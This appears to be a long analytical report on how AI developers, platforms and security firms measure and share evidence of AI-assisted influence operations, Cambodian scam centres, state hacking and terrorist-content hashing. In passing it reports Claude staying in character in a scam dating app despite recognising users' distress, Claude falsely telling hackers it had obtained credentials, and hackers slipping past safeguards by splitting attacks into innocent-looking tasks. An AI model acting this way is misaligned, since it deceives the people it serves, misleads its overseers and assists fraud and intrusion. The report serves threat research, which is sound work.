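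Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several platforms. But Nimmo's test also requires breakouts, and Anthropic found none. Stop News fell to Category 2 for lacking them. Category 3 could still be right for the Bangladeshi operation if some of the channels belonged to outsiders who chose to repost the videos, but Anthropic did not show this.

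Anthropic's rating of the Emirati case has the same weakness. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts as part of a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Anthropic chose Category 3 because the campaign was active on several platforms, but it did not cite the breakouts that Category 3 requires. It said a higher category would require evidence of broad public attention or policy impact.

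The evidence for Category 3 is a little stronger in the Iranian case. Channels aligned with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, carried some of the material on Eitaa. But one of the three operations had paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels, including some tied to the Guards. Nimmo counts only organic spread, so paid placements would not qualify.

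Anthropic placed three other operations in Category 2 on similar evidence. LKM, the Malaysian platform and the MEK network were all active on several platforms without a demonstrated breakout. The inconsistency may come from Anthropic's short description of the scale, which presents Categories 2 to 6 as rising levels of exposure and distribution but omits the test that separates Category 2 from Category 3.

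The MEK network also distributed material through its own satellite television and shortwave radio, but Anthropic rated it Category 2. That rating is reasonable if an operation's own media do not count as a breakout. By the same rule, Radio Lengo Songo's broadcasts would not count either, and the Bangui operation's Category 4 rating would depend only on the local outlets.

Anthropic may have rated the Kenyan campaign too low. The user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public support for the energy minister. Anthropic placed the campaign in Category 1 and concluded that it reached no real people. But Anthropic found local influencers in the network, and influencers usually have some real followers. X's view counts could show whether those followers saw the tweets.

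These distinctions matter in practice because Nimmo designed the scale partly to help investigators set priorities. He urged a quick response to Category 3 operations, which seldom stay there for long. Most operations either stall in the lower categories or soon reach the mainstream press. If being on several platforms is enough to put an operation in Category 3, responders will spend urgent effort on operations that have no audience beyond their own accounts.

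### Does a small audience mean the operation failed?

Anthropic concluded from these cases that influence operations often fail to reach a genuine audience. It said that most of the content it found had drawn little or no authentic engagement, and that in several cases it had intervened before the operation could build an audience. The early interventions are weaker evidence for this conclusion, because an operation that a developer stops before launch has no audience, however persuasive its posts might have been.

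Anthropic reported low engagement for LKM and the Kenyan campaign. For the Malaysian and Bangladeshi operations, it reported only that it had found no evidence of wider spread, and for the MEK network, it said it could not confirm how much real engagement the supporting accounts had drawn. The lack of evidence for these last three operations does not show that they had no audience, because limited visibility can produce the same result.

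The general claim may well be right. Many of the operations OpenAI examined in 2024 had been posting publicly and still had hardly any followers or replies, so an early ban could not explain their failure. Anthropic's cases add less support than their number suggests. The company is also judging the results of its own bans, and WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) noted that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

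Platforms could help settle the question by reporting, for each operation, how many real accounts had seen its posts before the ban and how long it had been running. If operations that ran for a year reached no more real accounts than those that ran for a month, early bans would not be the main reason for small audiences. Platforms would need to count separately any operations stopped before their first post.

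Like the harassment of Hui Bo, part of the MEK network's work did not need a large audience. The network copied a real activist's Telegram account. Its AI agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not realize that AI was involved. The network also analyzed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sorted potential targets by details such as arrest history. Iran jails dissidents, so a leak of those files could endanger people even if nobody shared any of the network's posts.

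Category 2 does not measure that danger, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* lists individual conversations among the gaps it proposes to fill. The same problem arose in Anthropic's first influence case, in 2025, which involved more than 100 AI-run personas that engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts on Facebook and X. None of their content went viral, and the operator was not trying to make it do so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Chatbot Used for Automated Political Messaging*. The figure of tens of thousands is ambiguous, because a persona can "engage" with a stranger by liking a post, and the stranger may never notice.

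The Emirati operation targeted an even smaller audience, perhaps because its user cared more about reaching a few diplomats than about getting a million views on X. The user wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic's overview of the nine cases says ghost-written testimony reached a live session, but the case study says the company could not confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

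### What early sight can and cannot stop

The argument for early detection is strong, even if its effect on audiences is hard to measure. Nimmo wrote in 2020 that investigators very rarely find an operation at the start, so they have to work from partial evidence while it continues. An AI developer may see the plan first. In the Emirati case, a standing instruction file gave the goal as dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide and named senior officials as the intended readers of the work. A social media platform that found the fake accounts would have had to infer the purpose and the sponsor from their posts.

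Early detection can also give platforms time to prepare. In a surveillance case in the same report, Anthropic banned a user whose project was still in its pilot stage. The user had generated more than 255 social media identities, apparently for later use as fake accounts. Anthropic did not believe anyone had used them operationally. With a list of the handles, a platform could watch for those accounts before they contacted anyone.

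Claude also sometimes refuses a harmful step, which can reduce the harm without ending the operation. In the Bangui case, the user wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude objected to a defamatory dossier, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued to build the same system.

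A ban similarly cuts off one supply of text but leaves websites, social media accounts and scheduled videos in place. The user may also come back. The Kenyan user in OpenAI's tip had returned to the company's service after earlier misuse, and Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi user to try to open new accounts. Other firms have to act on the parts of an operation that the developer does not control.

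Published indicators help with this, but some stay useful longer than others. LKM's 70 sites shared a deployment identifier, a code that tied them to one hosting account. Another investigator could use that code to connect sites that looked independent, and the hosting company could close them together. But once LKM reads about it, the agency can put each new site on a separate account. Habits such as the Bangladeshi program's fixed batches may take more effort to change, but only another AI developer would see them. Some of the indicators in the Russian state-media case were well-known outlets such as Sputnik, which platforms had little need of Anthropic's help to identify.

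Publication can also cast suspicion on the wrong people. The Straits Times reported that the Turkish company in the Malaysian case had denied involvement. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* (2026) carried a statement from Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri, which also uses the initials BBS. The company said its only connection with the domain in Anthropic's report was a similar name. If true, the statement clears a company that Anthropic may never have meant to accuse, but it does not identify who ran the platform. The domain's registrar should have a customer name and a payment record, which would be better evidence than the initials.

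## Scam centres in Cambodia: OpenAI, Meta and the missing payment data

Scams should be easier to measure than influence operations, because victims' payments leave records. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, OpenAI and Meta acted on each other's leads about scam centres in Cambodia and published accounts of what they found. Neither published a loss figure for these cases based on payment records.

Scam centres are compounds where criminal groups make workers defraud strangers online, often under threat of violence. Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) cites an estimate from the United States Institute of Peace that the groups force up to 300,000 people into this work and steal about $64 billion a year. The groups move each target from one service to another so that no company sees the whole scam.

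### Who tipped off whom

In the earliest of these exchanges, OpenAI found people using its models to write and translate material for a new scam compound in Cambodia, and told Meta. Meta says this information led to its investigation, which found the compound targeting people in Japanese and Chinese. Meta disrupted the activity but did not say how many accounts it removed or whether anyone had lost money.

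It is less clear which company shared information first in 2025. That August, Meta announced in *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) that WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI had disrupted scams linked to a Cambodian centre. The details match an operation that Nimmo and colleagues had described in June under the name "Wrong Number". Neither company said who noticed the operation first or which account details they exchanged.

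OpenAI learned about the operation partly by luck. The crew texted job offers to what looked like random British phone numbers, and one belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The text led to WhatsApp, and then to a "mentor" on Telegram who assigned tasks such as liking TikTok videos. The crew offered more than $5 per like, although some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes. Mentors showed recruits their supposed earnings and then asked for a deposit. One message told a target to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and send it to an unnamed merchant.

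The crew mostly asked ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and languages including English, Spanish and Swahili. The first WhatsApp and Telegram messages did not appear to come from ChatGPT, so OpenAI's logs would not have included them.

OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts but did not say how many there were. Meta reported banning more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts in the first half of 2025, a total that covers scam centres worldwide and includes accounts that Meta closed before the centres could use them.

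Nimmo and colleagues saw conversations in which Wrong Number's "employees" demanded refunds, which suggests they had paid. This is the best evidence that people lost money to the scheme. It is stronger than a scammer's boast, but it doesn't show how much they lost in total. The investigators also saw real users defending the supposed employers on social media. Some of these schemes reportedly used new recruits' fees to pay existing ones, so a few defenders may have received money.

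### What the scammers said after the bans

Another crew, also probably in Cambodia, texted American numbers and again reached an OpenAI investigator. The texts invited people to WhatsApp groups with names resembling that of a legitimate investment firm. In each group, about half a dozen accounts discussed trading, with one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. According to OpenAI, the scammers wrote every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

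After WhatsApp closed this crew's groups, the crew sent the investigator a WhatsApp message blaming a competitor's false report. The crew therefore still had at least one working account. WhatsApp could have used the sender's number to look for other accounts, but OpenAI did not say whether it passed the number on.

Nimmo and colleagues wrote that by October 2025 each company had given the other information that contributed to further investigation and enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a later case, in which OpenAI followed a lead from WhatsApp and investigated a network probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet. The network mixed romance, investment and gambling scams, and some of its members posed as police officers collecting fines. OpenAI passed further signals to unnamed industry partners and authorities.

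The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets and that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify the losses and said their full scale was unknown.

The same accounts also contained evidence of harm to the compound's workers. Users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. A bank tracing the stolen money would probably learn nothing about how the compound treated its workers. These records could help police find people the compound was holding, although OpenAI could not establish any individual worker's circumstances.

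### Date Bait from advertisement to final payment

Date Bait, which OpenAI exposed in February 2026, was more automated. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one customer that had connected its own software to OpenAI's models. A few users identified themselves as scam workers in Cambodia, for example by giving "scammer" as their occupation when they asked for tax advice.

The crew used ChatGPT to write advertisements for "Klub Romantis", a supposed high-end dating and escort service. Men who clicked reached the chatbot receptionist, which showed them a menu of types of women and relationships to choose from. It then sent them to Telegram with a promotional code and a tracking link, the kind marketers use to see where customers come from.

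On Telegram, human operators and automated software continued the conversation in increasingly sexual language. They directed the men to dating sites called "LoveCode" and "SexAction". The sites showed profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating invented customers on their prizes.

A "mentor" then took over and gave the man a series of tasks that required payment, such as buying a VIP card, supporting a "chosen girl" in a competition or paying a hotel deposit. The mentors used ChatGPT to write and translate the messages that pressed men to continue.

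The scammers called the last payment the "kill". They invented charges to obtain it, such as a "verification deposit" or "compensation settlement". In one letter, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error and promised him a bonus of 39.86 million afterwards. OpenAI converted the payment to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200, so the published figure is probably ten times too high. Once a man had sent as much as they thought he could, the scammers blocked him on Telegram and marked his case as closed.

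The crew ran the scam much like a sales department, with teams for "Lead Generation" and "Reception". They used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to help write daily status reports.

### Hundreds of targets or hundreds of victims?

OpenAI said in its description of the Date Bait crew that the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. In its assessment of the impact, it was more cautious and gave only unverified figures from the scammers' own inputs: hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day.

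A target may stop replying before paying anything. OpenAI did not explain how it got from hundreds of targets to hundreds of victims, so the more cautious wording, which refers only to targets, is the better guide to what it knew. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026), a Reuters summary, repeated the less cautious claim that the scam had likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month.

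The two descriptions could both be true. If the crew took $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month, the average victim would lose $300, a quarter of the payment demanded in the letter. That would suggest that most men stopped paying before the "kill". But these numbers are illustrative. "Thousands" could also mean $9,000 a day, which would make the average loss $900.

### Records that could settle the losses

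Several companies and public bodies probably hold parts of the answer.

| Record | Holder | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising account | Social network | How many people saw and clicked the advertisements, and who paid for them | Whether anyone who clicked lost money |
| Chatbot logs | OpenAI, for conversations that used its models | How many people talked to the automated receptionist | Conversations that human operators handled without ChatGPT |
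| Account activity | Telegram | How many people reached a mentor, and when the crew blocked them | Payments made elsewhere |
| Receiving accounts | Banks and digital wallet firms | Who paid, how much, and where the money went next | Accounts that nobody has linked to the crew |
| Complaints | Police and victims' banks | What victims say happened and what they lost | Victims who never complained |

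The receiving accounts would be the most useful, because they could show how many victims there were and how much they lost in total. Investigators would have to count people rather than transfers, since the scam was designed to take several payments from each man. They would also have to subtract from the total any money the scammers had sent back to build trust.

With a single account number, the receiving bank could look for other people who had paid into the same account, although privacy and banking law limit sharing of the results. The number might come from a complaint or from payment instructions that a mentor had pasted into ChatGPT. OpenAI did not say whether it had found any account numbers.

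It also did not name a bank, wallet provider or cryptocurrency exchange as a partner in Date Bait. In its account of the 2025 disruption, Meta mentions deposits into a cryptocurrency account but does not name the exchange. In 2024 Meta named two cryptocurrency companies, Coinbase and Ripple, as members of the Tech Against Scams Coalition, but did not say that either had worked on the Cambodian case.

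Payment firms may have helped without being publicly credited. Meta has a separate exchange with banks, and OpenAI signed an industry accord on scams in 2026. But the published accounts of these cases contain no sign that a payment firm told OpenAI what victims had lost.

### False Witness and the fake complaint form

Police complaints could fill some of the gap, but one scam was designed to intercept them. The group behind "False Witness", also very likely in Cambodia, offered to recover money for people who had been defrauded. It used ChatGPT to write material for at least six fake law firms and impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online fraud.

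Social media posts and advertisements promoted the fake firms. The "lawyers" told victims that they worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and would charge nothing until they had recovered the money. But they then asked for an advance, such as a 15 per cent "service fee" or a deposit to activate an account. They asked for cryptocurrency and a screenshot as proof of payment.

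A website linked to the scam copied the IC3's, and its "file a complaint" button led to a Telegram account the scammers had set up. A victim who used it would believe he was reporting his loss to the FBI while giving his details to people planning to defraud him again. The scammers also produced fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. Both tricks would make official complaint figures too low.

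The scammers' inputs again suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI again could not verify the losses. This time, though, there was evidence from outside the model. The FBI had issued a public alert in August 2025, about six months before OpenAI's report, and at least one of the impersonated law firms had published a warning. FBI officials said the scam exploited vulnerable people, particularly the elderly, who wanted their money back quickly.

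These warnings make it much more likely that False Witness reached real people, but they do not show how much victims lost. OpenAI cited no FBI figures for complaints or total losses, and it did not explain how it matched the alert to the accounts it banned. Many crews run recovery scams, so the FBI would need to compare names, websites or wallet addresses from its complaints with those in OpenAI's records to work out how much harm this crew did.

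Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* describes Scam.org, another place where victims can submit details of a scam. OpenAI launched the site with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international group of companies and public bodies. The alliance can pass the details to companies and perhaps to the police. If they included wallet addresses and the sums paid, they would supply some of what OpenAI lacked in False Witness.

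### Dating apps that hid their payments

The scam section of Anthropic's September 2026 report covers the China-based studio whose dating apps used Claude to play most of the "people" on them. Anthropic had better figures than OpenAI had for Date Bait because Claude conducted the conversations automatically. The personas accounted for roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, an average of at most about 94 for each of the apps' 25,000 or more users.

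About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people the studio had recruited as gig workers. They handled video calls and followed users on social media, which made the apps look authentic. When they messaged users, they tapped one of three replies suggested by another company's model. The studio's software also invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

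Anthropic could read the conversations, but individual exchanges did not reveal the scam. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a conversation showed that the user was paying to talk to someone he believed was human. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character.

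Users paid with coins, and Apple and Google should have records of the coins bought through their app stores. However, the apps also contained a browser that could send users to outside payment processors, and the studio could switch this browser off while the stores were reviewing an app. The stores' sales records could therefore be missing much of what users spent.

Anthropic did not name the outside processors or say that it had contacted them. The processors would know how much they had collected and how many customers had disputed a charge.

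Even complete payment records would not show exactly how much dating-app users lost. In Date Bait, a man who pays a "verification deposit" gets nothing for it, so he loses the full amount. Dating-app users, however, received conversations, some of them with real people, and may never have learned that most of the profiles were fake. The apps' revenue would be an upper limit on users' financial losses, and a lower estimate would require deciding how much of it users paid because they were deceived.

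Anthropic mentioned one similar earlier case, from 2025, in which someone built a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. Counting the bot's users would mean counting scammers, each of whom might have many victims.

### Three scam checks for every scam

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them.

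It is unclear what the estimate counts. OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* attributes it to Jack Stubbs, a threat investigator at the company. It says that "scam checks" account for around 15 million messages a month, and that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025), OpenAI's summary of a talk by Stubbs, compares "interactions" with attempts. Neither version includes the words "up to".

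The choice of unit matters because one person may send five messages about a single suspicious text, while a scammer may translate a whole group conversation in one request. If the ratio compared messages with messages, 15 million checks would imply at least five million messages from scammers every month. OpenAI has not published a figure for scammers' use.

Scammers' use is also harder to recognise. Stubbs told Fox News that the most common misuse was basic translation, and a request to translate a friendly message looks much the same whoever sends it. If OpenAI counts only the scammers it detects, the true ratio is lower than three to one. Some scam checks must also concern genuine messages from banks or employers, where there was no scam to avoid.

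The ratio would not measure losses even if both counts were perfect. A scammer can send one piece of generated text to many people. A cold-call message from Wrong Number went to eight phone numbers at once. A check usually protects only the person who makes it, who is already suspicious enough to ask. OpenAI cites an average loss of $9,000 per victim of investment scams in the United States in 2024. One such loss could occur alongside any number of checks by people who would have deleted the message anyway.

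The people most at risk from scams may also be the least likely to use AI to check for them. In a survey that OpenAI quoted, 16 per cent of older Americans had used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 36 per cent of all adults. In False Witness, the FBI was particularly worried about older people.

OpenAI has better evidence of a benefit than the ratio. For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, it saw ChatGPT help people correctly identify that scam, so some of the targets had evidently asked the model for advice. OpenAI could count the separate users who asked about an operation's messages to get a minimum for the number of people it reached. To learn how much money the advice saved, OpenAI would also need to know which of those users went on to pay, and their banks have that information.

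## Hacking cases and the security firms that see the victims

Companies pay security firms to watch their networks, so hacking victims are easier to find than victims of scams or propaganda. A firm such as Microsoft can see the same intrusion on many customers' computers, but it seldom sees the hackers preparing. An AI developer can sometimes see that preparation if the hackers use its model.

### A report without indicators

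In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into companies and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Over ten days, the company banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

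Anthropic published no indicators, such as server addresses, domains or file hashes. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation can infer that the same campaign hit it if it finds the same tools or attacking computers in its records. A chemical manufacturer could learn from Anthropic's report that the hackers had targeted its industry, but it had no indicators to search its logs for.

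Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, wrote of Anthropic's report, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." He added that the hackers used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. A consultant quoted by The Stack scored the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted specifics such as prompts, code samples and failures.

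Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to give them to the public.

Klein's reply does not help a defender outside those private circles. Secrecy can help a security firm watch a hacker's servers without alerting him, but GTG-1002 already knew that Anthropic had banned its accounts. Still, publishing indicators might have achieved less than the critics hoped. The group relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, so file hashes would have caught little. Server addresses would have been more useful, at least until the hackers changed them.

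### What changed in September 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic published indicators, including internet addresses, domains and Telegram group identifiers, for five of the six hacking groups it profiled under their own labels. It also listed "skills", the reusable instructions that hackers wrote for their AI agents. These are closer to what Easterly had asked for, but Anthropic did not say whether the criticism had influenced it.

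The exception was GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations and looked for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic did not explain the omission, but it may have worried about pointing other hackers to flaws that the manufacturers had not yet fixed.

### Two views of the same hotel networks

Anthropic assessed that one of the five groups, GTG-20006, spied for Russia. The group tampered with hotel wifi so that guests who connected could end up on fake sign-in pages or download malware disguised as updates. Microsoft (2026) had described this activity on 31 July under the name CaptiveCrunch. It attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, part of a larger group called Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

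| Question | Microsoft, from the victims' side | Anthropic, from the operator's side |
|---|---|---|
| How did the hackers get into the hotel networks? | Still under investigation; similar equipment at many sites suggested access to a shared service | They compromised at least three companies that run guest wifi, and used administrators' credentials |
| Whom did they want to reach? | Corporate travellers, in the view of the security firm ReliaQuest, which Microsoft cited | People connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers |
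| Which devices did they attack? | Windows computers, with signs of interest in Android | Windows, Android and iOS devices |
| What did they use AI for? | A significant portion of operations; comments in one program suggested AI-written code | Building tools, registering domains, sending phishing emails and sorting stolen data |

How the hackers got in matters most to hotels. If it was through a wifi supplier, a hotel that cleans only its own equipment remains exposed until the supplier locks the hackers out.

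Anthropic published this information at least a month after Microsoft's report, but Microsoft may have had it earlier. Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. None of the three companies has published what they exchanged, and OpenAI's role is particularly unclear.

Because of this collaboration, the two reports confirm each other less strongly than two separate investigations would. Anthropic described its attribution as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which adds little independent evidence that the SVR was responsible. According to CPO Magazine, ReliaQuest had instead linked a similar campaign to Russia's military intelligence agency.

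The technical details are a better match. Microsoft found malware it named CornFlake, which installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service". Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc", which is probably the same program.

### How security firms exchange indicators

Security firms avoid some of this confusion by using common formats. STIX is a standard way to record an indicator, including what to look for, which threat it belongs to and when it became valid. A companion standard, TAXII, lets one firm's computers collect new entries from another's. Banking, health care and other industries also run information sharing and analysis centres, where a member can warn the others about an attack, often without revealing that it was the victim. The US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to encourage such exchanges.

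Microsoft published 12 indicators for CaptiveCrunch: four domains, six internet addresses and two file hashes, each with the date it first appeared. It also supplied search queries that let customers look for signs of the campaign without understanding how the malware worked.

But indicators go out of date. GTG-20006's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt any program the products caught. The kind of file hash Microsoft published changes if even one character in the file changes, so each rebuild could make an old indicator useless.

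Hackers' habits change more slowly, and MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue of them called ATT&CK. It divides attacks into tactics (the hackers' aims at each stage) and techniques (how they pursue those aims). Each technique has a number, such as T1566 for phishing, so Microsoft and Anthropic can use the same number for something a group did even when they have different names for the group.

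Prompts fit these systems imperfectly. ATT&CK has a number for developing malware, but a request to Claude for help with it leaves no trace on the victim's network, so a defender cannot search for it there. The request may also be innocent. GTG-1002 split its attacks into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Another company that received just one of those prompts could easily mistake the hacker for a real tester.

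Account details can be misleading too. Some hackers in the 2026 report stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, and used them to run their attacks. If Anthropic passed on the name attached to such an account, it would be naming a victim as a suspect. If it recognises the theft, it can use the name to warn the victim. Anthropic said it had worked with victims, authorities and industry partners in the cases linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it.

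### What 832 banned accounts showed

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined how well a year of misuse fitted ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack tactics and techniques. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

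They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a case with no known victim would score zero. Adding them makes sense for a developer that rarely sees victims, but the resulting score measures how concerning the misuse was rather than how much damage it caused.

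About two-thirds of the accounts, 560, used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more. Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. MITRE ATT&CK has no number for that behaviour, though its entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, describes the automation in prose. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour to the framework.

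Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to map, so the percentages do not describe everyone Anthropic banned, let alone hackers it missed or those who used other models. They acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They also treated each account as one actor, although one person can have many, as the Bangladeshi propagandist with 29 did. The higher scores for lateral movement may be partly circular, because spreading through a live network probably raises the impact part of the score.

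### Comparing prompts with real breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* presents an earlier version of Anthropic's data, covering 793 actors, alongside evidence from victims. Verizon, a telecoms company, collects anonymised records from almost a hundred contributors, including police, insurers and firms that investigate breaches. It converts the records to a common format, VERIS, which covers who acted, what they did, what they affected and how. The 2026 edition includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

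Phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but its share of real breaches stayed at 16 per cent, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). That share should have grown if AI had made phishing much more successful than other methods. Verizon suggested that AI might not be raising phishing's success rate against organisations, though it could not measure fraud against individuals.

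This is a useful but not decisive check on the developer's data. Phishing's share of breaches could stay the same while the total number of breaches increased. The two datasets also overlap for only eight months, from March to October 2025, and Verizon did not match individual Claude accounts to individual breaches.

Verizon's findings also supported Beaumont's view that defenders could already detect much of this activity. The median AI-assisted technique appeared in 55 known pieces of malware or hacking tools. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none.

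Verizon reported that fewer than 1 per cent of the 793 actors were high or critical risk. The figure in Anthropic's later study was 56 per cent, but it included medium risk, so both could be right. The two sets of ratings may still not be comparable, because Verizon listed the choice of platform, such as a coding tool or chatbot, among the signals behind the ratings it reported, while Guru and colleagues found that platform had no bearing on risk.

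### Counting victims

A break-in is easier to confirm than a change of opinion because a company can check its network for malware, unfamiliar sign-ins and copied files. Security firms can also count victims across their customers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Microsoft had identified more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices affected by a separate Russian campaign against internet routers.

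AI developers need this outside evidence because a model's reports of its own success can be wrong. Claude sometimes told GTG-1002 that it had obtained working credentials when it had not. If Anthropic had relied on those claims, it would have counted too many intrusions. It could also have missed some of the later damage, because the group appears to have handed its access to other teams.

Even confirmed figures depend on who counts as a victim. CyberScoop wrote that GTG-1002 had breached at least 30 organisations, but 30 was roughly the number of targets. Anthropic counted more than 20 targets for GTG-20006 and said the group had taken email records from at least eight organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft said how many hotel guests had lost data. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software company and took data from about 200 of its customers, so the number of victims depends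 on whether those customers are included.

OpenAI's reports routinely say that the company then shared "relevant indicators with industry partners". Anthropic is similarly vague on its *Threat Intelligence* page, where it promises to share findings "when relevant". Readers cannot tell from either phrase which indicators the company sent, who received them, or whether they arrived in time to stop an intrusion. OpenAI could withhold the victims' names and still report, for example, that it had sent six server addresses to three security firms, which then found hackers in 11 networks and removed them.

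## GIFCT: sharing hashes of terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit organisation through which technology companies help one another find terrorist material. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, short codes that identify files. GIFCT publishes the names of its members, the size of the database and the rules for what members may add.

### How a hash gets from one company to another

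If a moderator at a video site finds an Islamic State recruitment film, the site's software computes one or more hashes from it. The moderator adds labels for the group that made the film and the kind of behaviour it shows. The site uploads the hashes and labels to the database, but not the film or any details of the user who posted it.

A file-storage company that belongs to GIFCT computes hashes of its own customers' files and compares them with the database. If one matches, an employee can open the file and check it, because the company still has the customer's copy. The company then applies its own rules, and might delete the file or keep it because a journalist had stored it for research. It can also record in the database whether it agrees with the label.

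GIFCT (2025) stresses that adding a hash does not automatically trigger action on another member's service. However, a member can set its own software to delete every match without human review.

Companies can exchange hashes of illegal or disturbing files because it is hard to rebuild a picture from its hash. However, in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, acknowledged signs that AI systems could reverse some types of hash.

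### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash, such as MD5, is quick to compute and rarely matches the wrong file. However, it matches only identical files, so any edit prevents a match. The malware hashes Microsoft published have the same limitation.

A perceptual hash, such as PDQ or PhotoDNA, gives similar codes to pictures that look alike. A simple version shrinks a picture to a grid of 16 grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is lighter than average and 0 for each darker one. Suppose a propaganda picture and a copy with a small logo in one corner produce these two strings:

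- Original: 1100 1010 0111 0001
- Copy with logo: 1100 1000 0111 0011

The strings differ in the seventh and fifteenth positions, so the distance between them is 2. A company chooses a threshold, the largest distance it will treat as a match. The table includes two more pictures and shows the results at three thresholds.

| Picture | Hash | Distance from original | Threshold 1 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 |
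|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with logo | 1100 1000 0111 0011 | 2 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Cropped copy with caption | 1110 1011 0101 1011 | 5 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Unrelated news photograph | 1000 1110 0111 0100 | 4 | No match | No match | False match |

No threshold gets all three right, because the news photograph happens to be closer to the original than the cropped copy is.

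False matches increase quickly as the threshold rises. Sixteen bits can form 65,536 different strings, of which 697 lie within a distance of 3 from the original and 6,885 within a distance of 5. If unrelated pictures produced random strings, about 1 per cent of them would match by accident at a threshold of 3 and more than 10 per cent at a threshold of 5.

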